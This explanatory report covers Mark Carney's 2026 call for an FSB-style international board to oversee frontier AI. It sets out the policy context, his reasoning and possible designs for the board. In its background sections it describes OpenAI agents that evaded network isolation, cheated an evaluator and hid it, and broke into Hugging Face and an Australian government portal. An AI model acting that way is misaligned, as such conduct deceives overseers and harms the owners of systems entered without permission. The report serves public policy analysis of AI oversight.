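# Mark Carney's September 2026 call for a global technology stability board to oversee AI

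## Why had AI safety become a diplomatic issue by September 2026?

In mid-September 2026 Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, said the world should have a body for "technology stability" to deal with artificial intelligence (AI). His model was the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the body in Basel, Switzerland, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate rules for preventing financial crises. Evan Solomon, Carney's AI minister, calls the proposed body a "technology stability board". No such board had been created by early December 2026.

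Carney had chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018. He became governor of the Bank of Canada, the country's central bank, in 2008, the year of the worldwide financial crisis, and ran the Bank of England from 2013 to 2020. He entered elected politics in 2025. Canada's Liberal Party chose him as its leader that March, which made him prime minister, and he won a general election the following month.

### Who tests AI models

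Carney's proposal concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a few companies build such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they increasingly run them as agents. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) defines an agent as software that performs tasks independently on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot waits for the next question or instruction.

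Before releasing a frontier model, a company normally tests it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who oversee it. Most of this pre-release evaluation happens inside the company that built the model and hopes to sell it. Outside testers include METR, an American non-profit, and the AI safety institutes, which are national government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain founded the first institute in November 2023, around an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and later replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. Canada's institute received $50 million in the country's recent AI strategy, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026). The British and American institutes began testing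 unreleased models by agreement with the companies and had no legal power to demand the models.

People often use "regulating AI" to cover three jobs that different institutions can do. Setting a standard means writing a common rule, for instance that no company should release a model before testing whether it can help make a biological weapon. Supervision means checking that a particular company ran the tests properly. Enforcement means using the law against a company that did not, with a fine or an order to hold the model back. In international finance, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) works on common standards, while national authorities supervise the banks and enforce the law. Countries can therefore create an international body that only sets standards without giving up legal power over their own companies.

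Governments discussed the dangers of AI at Bletchley in 2023. According to BNN Bloomberg, warnings then largely faded from the headlines once the Trump administration, which opposes regulation, took office and other countries, including Canada, turned to the economic benefits. Attention had returned by late September 2026. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at that month's United Nations General Assembly debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Those speeches covered access to AI and accountability for it as well as safety, so the count measures attention to AI in general. The alarm about control came from an event at OpenAI that summer.

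### The Hugging Face incident

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a company whose online platform developers use to share AI models and data, reported that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible, according to the chronology in *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

On 21 September, governments received an official scientific account of what OpenAI's agents had done from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an independent investigation by METR. OpenAI had been training and testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks. Between May and July, with no human directing the individual steps, the agents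 got round network restrictions and passed messages between test runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to cover this up, and broke into some of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The intrusion directly harmed nobody and its economic cost was minimal, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* described it as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models. OpenAI first treated the matter as a security failure. It later concluded that the models had used "misaligned" strategies, meaning ones that conflict with what their developers intend, to solve hard tasks. It also disclosed that the model mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only. This matters for any oversight scheme that begins at release, because the incident mainly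 involved a model that OpenAI had not put on sale and happened during the kind of work meant to make models safe to sell.

In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel gave two explanations for what had gone wrong. It called the neglect of basic cybersecurity the default interpretation and the immediate lesson. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, better cybersecurity will not be enough, because a more capable agent may understand the safeguards and plan around them. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long named three conditions for a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three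 had now come together in a real system.

The panel used "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It did not predict a severe case, and it gave no probability or date for one. But it was not reassured that people had stopped the agents this time. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the panel's earlier preliminary report had warned that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control.

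In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had treated a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and sidelined ordinary corporate liability law. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argued that talk of rogue agents can thwart investigations. By early November, according to Nguyen and colleagues, a US Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection agency) had opened inquiries. A group of state attorneys general was investigating jointly, and those of Florida, Montana, Alabama and California had opened their own inquiries.

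This dispute affects whether the world needs a new institution. American courts and regulators can deal with OpenAI if it was just careless, but punishing one firm in one country won't reduce the risk from other firms if the cause is training methods that the whole industry uses. There is some evidence for both explanations. The panel itself acknowledged that OpenAI had overlooked basic precautions, but 80,000 Hours noted that two other AI companies also disclosed incidents after the Hugging Face affair, though these did no significant damage either.

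AI safety had become a diplomatic issue mostly because the problem was international. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed that a failure at one company can spread to other companies and other countries. It added that each company or government sees only some of the incidents, and so may miss a pattern that is starting to form. The panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a question of collective security as well as of how companies govern themselves.

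### The Australian breach

Australia soon reported an AI failure that had crossed a border into its government's own systems. On 23 September, in New York for the General Assembly, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a health department website. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report, the agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service on 18 June. Researchers use this portal for aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. When the portal denied the agent information, it found a way round the restriction. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that nobody had asked it to do so, and that this was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the Australian government's computers.

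The government said the agent reached no personal information, and Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive". OpenAI's review found no evidence of access to patient records, as Compton (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*. Albanese was angry about how his government found out. OpenAI told it on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, in an email to a department's generic address. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Part of the delay may reflect how long OpenAI took to notice the intrusion, since the company said it had notified Australia after discovering the activity. Australia's security agencies had not noticed it. Albanese announced an inquiry into their failure and into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

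Carney made his proposal before the breach became public, so it cannot have been part of his public case. But the news reached world leaders while they were together in New York, and it showed that a foreign government had depended on a private company's email to learn that the company's software had been inside its systems.

### Amodei's essay and the response to it

Pressure also came from inside the companies. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described in *How to pace the US frontier*. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. That same week, OpenAI delayed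 its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. His first reason was that since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, chiefly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's estimate, and a more definite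 one than the UN panel was willing to make. Amodei did not treat the incident as OpenAI's problem alone, writing that similar but milder ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

By "pacing" he did not mean a halt to training. He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm it. He proposed to get there in three steps:

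- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
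- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The last step turns a question of company policy into one of foreign policy. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Amodei applied the same reasoning to countries, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American firms slowed by more than their lead over China. He thought it possible but difficult for the United States and its adversaries to agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

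Three of Dario Amodei's main competitors backed him within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after Amodei's essay appeared. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed early in the afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through.

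The backers agreed on less than it appeared. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and days before the essay his company had pledged to push for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, according to ABC News's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). But Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the backers did not help sketch out the details, and Berkowitz doubted whether they even agreed on what "slow" meant.

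Other powerful people rejected the idea. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, as ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He expected competition and market forces to push companies to do so. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips most of the industry relies on, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know this was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms shape to their own advantage. President Trump also opposed the calls for action.

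### The gap in authority

When Carney spoke, several of the people who build frontier AI were saying in public that they could not make it safe by acting separately, but no international authority existed to coordinate them. Companies tested their own models and decided for themselves when to release them, though national institutes in some countries also tested them. The European Union had gone further than most by placing legal duties on makers of the most capable models, but its law binds only those that do business there. The UN had a scientific panel, which assesses evidence but makes no recommendations, and a forum where governments discuss AI.

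Countries that host no frontier company had the least say, although Australia's experience suggests that they are also exposed. Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN expert body on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only "a handful of AI companies" and their host governments can slow AI development. No international body could require a company to submit a frontier model for testing, or delay the model's release if it failed.

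## What did Carney say, and why did he want such a body?

The only record found of Carney's September call is one sentence of reported speech. It comes at the end of a short item about his AI minister, Evan Solomon, which the Canadian Press, the country's national news agency, ran on Tuesday 22 September. The item, published by BNN Bloomberg as *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), reports that Carney said "last week" that a global "technology stability" body along the lines of the FSB would make sense. Only the words "technology stability" are quoted as Carney's own, and "would make sense" is the reporter's paraphrase. No transcript or recording of the remarks has turned up, though one may well exist, so Carney's exact words are unknown, as are the day, the place and the audience.

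Counted from Tuesday 22 September, "last week" means a day from 14 to 20 September. On 23 September, Solomon told reporters that he had met his international counterparts after Carney spoke to other leaders about setting up the board, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Solomon had discussed the subject with other G20 countries on Friday 18 September. If he was including that discussion, Carney had spoken to the leaders by then.

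The agency's wording changed between the two days. On 22 September it reported a general remark by Carney that such a body would make sense. On 23 September it reported that he was talking to other leaders about creating one, which commits a prime minister to more than a remark does. He may have done both, or the agency may have described one conversation in two ways. In the later report, the agency also described the board's purpose, in its own words, as regulating AI. That goes further than the comparison with finance, because the FSB leaves regulation to national authorities.

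On this evidence, Carney endorsed an idea and raised it with other governments. Neither report says he made a formal proposal, with members, powers, a budget or a starting date. Solomon was more specific, saying on 22 September that a "technology stability board" would evaluate AI models before their release and that he had discussed it with his G7 counterparts that day. Reporters asked him the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, and the Canadian Press took his answer to suggest that it was not.

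Carney was already comparing AI oversight with the FSB in June, according to OpenAI's account of a meeting that month. If that account is right, he did not get the idea from Dario Amodei's essay, which appeared on Saturday 12 September, though the essay may have prompted him to speak when he did.

His government was also cautious about endorsing the alarm over AI. At a conference in Montreal on 16 September, Solomon called the growing appetite for AI regulation a "good thing", BNN Bloomberg reported, but he did not answer directly when asked whether AI posed an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he said. That week Carney was promoting Canada's AI strategy to investors in Toronto, as Jones reported in *Carney pitches Canada's AI for All strategy to global investors* (2026). It is unknown whether he mentioned the board there.

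### The Anthropic restrictions

Carney's reasons are clearer in his remarks from June, which were about a different problem. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic said it had taken its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. The Trump administration had directed the company to prevent foreign nationals from using them, according to Gillies and Ma's Associated Press story, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026).

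Anthropic had tightly limited access to Mythos, the more capable of the two, because it could outdo human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Fable was a restricted version for the general public that Anthropic had released widely only that week. Gillies and Ma described the directive as the US government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

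Governments normally use export controls to keep a sensitive product from leaving the country. This directive restricted access by nationality. As Gillies and Ma described it, it would have covered a Canadian using Fable in California as well as one in Toronto. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reported that every user outside the United States lost access, including those in allied countries. If Anthropic took the models offline entirely, Americans lost access too.

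Carney commented on Sunday 14 June, during a visit to Ireland before the G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains in France. He said the situation was the kind of thing that can happen when people rely too much on certain models. In his view, neither Anthropic nor Washington nor anyone else had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" and fail to build and diversify. He objected to the position that Canada and others were in, saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option." According to The Next Web, he also acknowledged that Washington had identified "some risks" with the models, and described a good flow of information between the two governments.

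Carney was making the same argument about trade. More than 70% of Canada's exports go to the United States, and he wants to double exports to other countries within a decade. Gillies and Ma reported that he linked the restrictions on Anthropic to this wider effort. The trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico was then up for renewal, and Carney had no separate meeting with President Trump scheduled at Évian.

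In Ireland, Carney also drew a direct parallel with the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web, which quoted him as saying "we have similar things in terms of model risk." The Associated Press account includes neither the quote nor the parallel, so both depend on The Next Web's report alone.

Bankers already use "model risk" as a technical term for the danger of losing money because a mathematical model is wrong or misused. Before 2008, many banks and credit-rating agencies relied on similar models of the American mortgage market, which underestimated the chance that borrowers across the country would default together. When the models failed, much of the industry was wrong at once.

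Carney seems to have stretched the term to cover AI models that many organisations depend on. If a country's hospitals, banks and tax office buy software from different suppliers, but all the suppliers have built their products on the same AI model, the services look independent but will all stop when the model goes offline. The restrictions a government ordered on Fable in June had much the same effect on customers who needed it as a malfunction would have had.

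The second part of the parallel is how trouble spreads. Banks in 2008 had lent heavily to one another, so when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, lenders could not tell which of its creditors would fail next and stopped lending even to sound institutions. Systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread through the connections between institutions and damage the whole system. For AI, Carney called for redundancy and diversity, meaning that users should have a backup and that it should not share the original's weakness. According to The Next Web, regulators applied the same principles to banks after Lehman fell.

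None of this required an international board, and neither report mentions Carney suggesting one in Ireland. A country can diversify on its own by buying from several suppliers or building its own models and data centres. A body like the FSB probably could not have kept Fable online for Canadians either, since Washington was acting under its own authority and a board that coordinates standards could not have overruled it. At most, agreed standards might have given Washington a reason to exempt allies that met them.

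### Canada's own AI strategy

The Anthropic restrictions gave Carney an example to support an argument he had made ten days earlier. On 4 June he launched AI for All, a $2.3 billion national strategy that included a supercomputer and other computing infrastructure under Canadian control. At the launch, he warned that foreign AI platforms could be turned against Canadians, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). His government's announcement, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), described Canada as among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale and listed three dangers of slow adoption: lower public trust, the departure of talented people and start-ups, and "critical parts of our AI ecosystem under foreign control".

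The strategy also gave the government a domestic reason to care about safety rules. It aimed to raise the share of Canadian businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, but Carney said Canada ranked near the bottom of countries for AI training, literacy and trust. A government that asks people to use a technology they distrust has an interest in showing that somebody competent is checking it. Carney is not on record as connecting this to the board, so this motive is an inference, but it would explain how he could court AI investors and favour international oversight in the same week.

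### The discussion at Évian

Carney went into the G7 summit of 15 to 17 June with modest expectations. "We need to make progress," he said in Ireland, but he warned there would be no "mission accomplished banner". He had spent 45 minutes discussing AI with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on the evening of the day Anthropic announced the shutdown. Carney's office had promised to make child safety standards a priority at the summit.

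On Wednesday 17 June, Carney, Trump and other heads of government met AI executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere. Altman proposed a forum or organisation where countries could set AI standards together, and Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave this account, which Hemmadi reported in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (2026).

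If Lehane is right, Altman suggested the forum and Carney offered the FSB as a model for it. Lehane is not impartial, because he works for Altman, and OpenAI gains if people believe that its chief executive proposed international standards and that a former central banker took the proposal seriously. Gomez, who sat next to Carney, supports part of Lehane's account. He told a technology conference in Paris the next day that there had been a consensus on finding "a way to align standards between the democracies", but his quoted remarks mention neither a new organisation nor the FSB. The best support for Lehane's account came in September, when the Canadian Press reported, independently of OpenAI, that Carney had made the same comparison to the FSB.

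The executives also discussed who should lead any international effort of this kind. Amodei and Hassabis reportedly wanted the United States to lead, and Carney reportedly said that it could. Hemmadi named no source for either claim, so both are weaker evidence than Lehane's account.

Carney's reported openness to American leadership is compatible with his warning three days earlier about dependence on American suppliers. A country can try to buy its technology from more places and still want the Americans to help write the common rules, since most of the companies those rules would have to bind are American. A standards body that Washington ignored would have little effect on OpenAI or Anthropic. The drawback is that the government that had just restricted Fable would have the largest say in the body.

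Gomez listed the use of AI for economic gain, child safety and cyber threats as subjects of the standards discussed at Évian, which were not mainly about AI systems escaping control. The Hugging Face incident could not have been on the participants' minds, because it came to light only in July. By 22 September Carney had signed a joint statement with other countries' leaders warning that AI systems had got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. He kept the same preferred model for an institution between June and September, even though the danger it was supposed to deal with had changed a good deal.

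This may be why the board's purpose is unclear. A body that helps democracies align their rules on child safety could work through committees and published guidance. But a body meant to catch a dangerous model before its release, as Solomon described it, needs access to the model and people who can test it.

### The argument behind the board

Carney's argument for the board has to be pieced together from remarks he made on different occasions and for different purposes. In its fullest form, it has four premises: AI failures cross borders; countries depend on a few foreign suppliers; no state can manage the resulting risk alone; and finance shows that rival states can agree on common rules. Carney plainly stated the premise about dependence. The other three are reconstructions, based on what someone would need to believe for a global body modelled on the FSB to make sense. He may well believe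 them, but the reports of his remarks from June and September don't include him saying so.

Dependence is therefore the best-documented part of his case, but by itself it does little to support a board, because Carney's own remedy for it was diversification. If all the alternative suppliers are American, one directive from Washington could still apply to all of them, which is why Canada's strategy includes infrastructure of its own. Even a country with its own models can be harmed by models built elsewhere. OpenAI's agent got into an Australian government website although Australia had not chosen to use it there, and diversifying Australia's suppliers would not have prevented that. An international body could help more with this problem, because it could press for common safeguards in the country where the agent is built.

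This makes the premise about borders more important to the argument than anything Carney said about suppliers. Andrew Bailey, who now holds two of Carney's former jobs, as governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, stated it most clearly. He told the G20 at the end of August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", as Fitzgerald reported in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026). Bailey was warning specifically about risks to the financial system. Carney's call for a global body implies that he agrees that AI's risks cross borders, and the joint statement he signed described the same kind of incident.

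The claim that no state can manage the risk alone is more open to dispute, and the June restrictions offer evidence on both sides. Washington acted by itself and had Fable offline within days of its release. But it was controlling who could use an American model, which did not make the model safer, and it had no such power over models built in China. The claim is much easier to accept for Canada, since Ottawa could not have issued an equivalent order to Anthropic. It is therefore strong for countries that import frontier AI and weaker for the United States, whose cooperation the board would most need.

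Carney has said things that point towards this premise. In May he told a political conference in Toronto that Canada had to build new institutions and reimagine old ones, the Calgary Journal reported. He argued that people's feeling of lost control over the cost of living, immigration and AI had fed a "politics of grievance". The speech shows that he turns to institutions to solve this sort of problem, but it was about public anxiety in general and only partly about AI. By November he was calling the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). That remark is closer to the premise, but it cannot show what he was thinking two months earlier.

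The last premise, about rivals agreeing, depends on what Carney meant by the comparison with finance. In Ireland he compared dangers, saying that a few AI models could become as central to an economy as a few banks were in 2008, and that their failure could spread in a similar way. At Évian, if Lehane's account is accurate, he compared institutions, saying that Altman's forum sounded like the FSB. Someone could accept either comparison and reject the other, for example by agreeing that AI carries systemic risk but doubting that an institution designed for banks can contain it. As a former chair of the FSB, Carney knows more directly than most politicians how governments agree on financial rules, but in the reports he does not explain which lessons from that work he thinks apply to AI.

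It is also unclear which rivals Carney had in mind. China belongs to the G20, which created the FSB, so a close copy of the FSB would include China. The discussion at Évian was about standards "between the democracies", and Gomez treated AI partly as a contest, saying that a democracy needed to hold second place behind the United States and that none did. But the Canadian Press called the body Carney had in mind "global", and Solomon took the idea to both G7 and G20 countries. If only democracies joined, Carney would need to show only that allies can agree, which is easier to believe than that rivals can. But the body would then have no Chinese members, and American companies could keep arguing that common safety rules would slow them down while their Chinese competitors caught up.

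## What would a technology stability board do?

Canadian officials have named three jobs for an international effort on AI: evaluating models before release, monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. Only the first comes from a description of the board itself. Solomon said on 22 September that the board would "evaluate AI models for testing before they are released", according to a Canadian Press paraphrase published by BNN Bloomberg. He may have meant that the board would test models, which would require a laboratory, or that it would decide which models others should test, which a committee could do.

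Carney named the other two jobs on 18 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. He suggested that countries start by working out how to monitor AI and sharing what they had learned from incidents, according to an AFP news agency report summarised in EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). AFP did not say who would organise this work or how countries would take part, and EconoTimes did not connect it to the board. Assigning the work to the board is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, since Carney had been promoting such a body for two months.

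Solomon raised the subject again on 3 December at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa. He told reporters that Canada believed something had to be in place very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### Testing a model before release

To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers typically build a small, vulnerable computer network, give the model a hacker's usual tools and see how far it gets. The result depends a good deal on which version of the model they test. The version on sale will normally refuse to attack a stranger's computers, but users keep finding ways round refusals, so testers want to know what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

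The American government already runs tests of this kind. In May 2026 its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the federal standards agency NIST, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so every major American developer was now taking part voluntarily, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* noted. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, and developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that it could look for national security risks. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, called the agreements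 "a striking turn" for a government that had promised light-touch regulation.

Britain has tested models for three years, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says no other country is as well placed to do it, according to The Next Web's *UK AI minister says AI testing is not enough, Fortune reports* (2026). A technology stability board could therefore leave the tests to national institutes. It would get them to agree on methods, so that a "dangerous" result meant the same in London and Washington, and ask a second institute to repeat any test whose result was in doubt. Some of the ties it would need already exist. For example, Canada and Britain renewed a partnership on AI security on 13 October, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

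Alternatively, the board could hire its own testers. It would then depend less on the governments that run the institutes, which also want their own companies to succeed. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reported general agreement among participants that the world needs independent evaluation beyond the AI safety institutes. But the board would have to outbid AI companies for a small pool of experts, pay for a lot of computing power and persuade companies to hand unreleased models to an international body.

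Somebody would have to decide who sees the test results. A detailed account of how a model broke into banking software would also show others how to do it, and the AI company will have trade secrets to protect. One workable arrangement would give the full results to the company and the institute that ran the test, a confidential summary to member governments, and a short finding to the public. Most governments would then have to take the summary on trust, but Canada has an institute whose staff could ask for the underlying data and understand it.

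### Monitoring and sharing lessons from incidents

Monitoring could range from reading companies' published reports to placing inspectors inside their offices. In a modest version, companies would regularly send the board figures on how people misuse their models and how often agents break their instructions. These figures would help show what happens when millions of people use a model for purposes its testers never thought of, which tests cannot measure. Participants in the discussions that Brookings covered wanted more real-world data of this kind, but acknowledged structural and timing obstacles to collecting it.

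To share lessons from incidents, a board would need to define an incident, which is difficult. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The two incidents from which governments most wanted to learn might not have met that definition alone. The Hugging Face incident directly harmed nobody and cost little, and the agent that got into the Australian health portal reached no personal information.

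A useful definition would therefore have to include near misses. California's SB 53, a state law passed in 2025, covers some near misses. It counts cases in which a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A board could go further and count any case in which an agent enters someone else's computers without permission, whatever the damage. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also wants more openness about near misses. He said on 23 November that this would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A broader definition would bring in more reports, though, and a small secretariat could easily miss the important one among thousands of trivial ones.

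The Australian case also shows why warnings need to reach the right officials. OpenAI sent its warning to a department's generic email address twelve weeks after the intrusion. Under a simple reporting scheme, each member country would name an office that answers at any hour. A company would have a fixed time, perhaps three days, after discovering an incident to tell its own regulator and the office in any affected country. The board would be told at the same time or soon after, and would later send all its members an account of the cause and the fix, with confidential details removed. Under this scheme, the right Australian officials would have known within days of OpenAI discovering the intrusion, though OpenAI would not have discovered it any sooner.

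Nothing like this existed for frontier AI in May 2026, when Miailhe (2026) told a meeting in Shanghai that the world had shared systems for exchanging information on finance, pandemics and climate but none for AI incidents and near misses. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), a regional network that advises APEC, hosted the meeting. That year it also ran an exercise in which about 40 people from government, business and research responded to a fictional AI-enabled disruption to shipping and trade. The first lesson it drew was that established channels for rapid communication across borders were lacking.

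Companies have a reason to stay quiet, however, since several American authorities opened inquiries after OpenAI's disclosures. A board could promise confidentiality to get franker reports, as some aviation authorities do when pilots report their own mistakes. But the public, and anyone the company had harmed, might then never learn what happened. One compromise would keep a report confidential but still allow prosecution and lawsuits based on other evidence.

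### What remains unspecified

Whichever of these jobs the board took on, its influence would depend on how it was organised. By early December 2026 neither Carney nor Solomon was on record as having settled any of the following:

- **Membership.** They have not said which countries would belong, or whether AI companies would have seats, observer status or no place at all.
- **Voting.** If the board needed unanimity, a government could veto a finding against its own company. If a majority were enough, the government that lost the vote might ignore it.
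- **Budget.** Company money would raise doubts about the board's independence, and government money would have to cover expensive staff and computing.
- **Seat.** The host country's laws would affect whether a court or an intelligence agency could get at the secrets that companies had shared.
- **Access to models.** Testers might get only what a paying customer gets, or a version with weaker safeguards, or the model's internal workings and training records.
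- **Power to delay a release.** Evaluating a model before release does not by itself imply any power to stop the release.
- **Relation to national AI safety institutes.** The board might coordinate them, check their work or duplicate it.

What the board could achieve would depend most on its access and its power to delay. The easiest way to see why is to compare how three possible versions of the board would handle the same model.

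### A hypothetical case

The company, the model and the board in this case are invented. An American company plans to put a new model on general sale in four weeks. Tests by the company and a national institute show that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little expert help. The company has trained the model to refuse requests to do this, but the institute's testers got round the refusals in two days.

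Suppose first that the board can only publish advice. It learns of the results only if the company or the institute chooses to share them. It then recommends that the company wait three months and, during that time, give the model to the makers of the affected software so they can find and fix the flaws. No country needs a new law for this, but the institute's agreement with the company must allow the institute to share its findings abroad. The board needs only a good summary of the tests and enough expertise to judge it.

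The company may well comply. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model for a similar reason without any international body asking it to, and a company that ignored a public warning would look very bad after an attack. But a rival may be about to release an equally capable model, in which case the company would lose customers by waiting and the flaws would be exposed anyway. If the company goes ahead with the release, the board can only warn governments, which can tell hospitals and banks to prepare. The board has to word any public warning carefully, because hackers will read it too.

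Now suppose the board sets standards and national regulators apply them. The board's members agreed the year before on a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra duties. Under their standard, if a model can carry out a serious attack without expert help, the company must not offer it to the general public until its safeguards have withstood outside testers' attempts to break them for a set period. This model is over the threshold and its safeguards failed in two days, so the regulator in the company's home country orders a delay.

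For that to happen, the home country must write the standard into law and empower its regulator to demand the model and the test records, order a delay and punish a refusal. The American reviews had no such backing when SecureWorld described them in May, although the Trump administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review. Without an American law, the standard would bind the company only in other markets. The EU's AI Act, for instance, lets the European Commission call on a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model and fine it for refusing. The company could then sell in the United States but not in Europe. This would give Europeans little protection, because a hacker using the model in America can attack a hospital in Lyon.

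In this version, the board needs less access to the model than the regulators do. Its job is to make sure they apply the standard in the same way, so it needs their findings and reasons more than it needs the model. This version is also the closest to the FSB.

Suppose finally that the board can block the release. It orders the company to keep the model off the market until the safeguards improve, and a court in the company's country enforces the order. Governments would almost certainly need a treaty to give an international body this power, and national laws to enforce its orders against a private company. They would also have to agree on how much evidence justifies an order, how quickly the board must decide and where the company can appeal. The board would need the model itself, with weaker safeguards, and either its own testers or institutes it trusted completely, because it would struggle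 to defend an order in court using only somebody else's summary.

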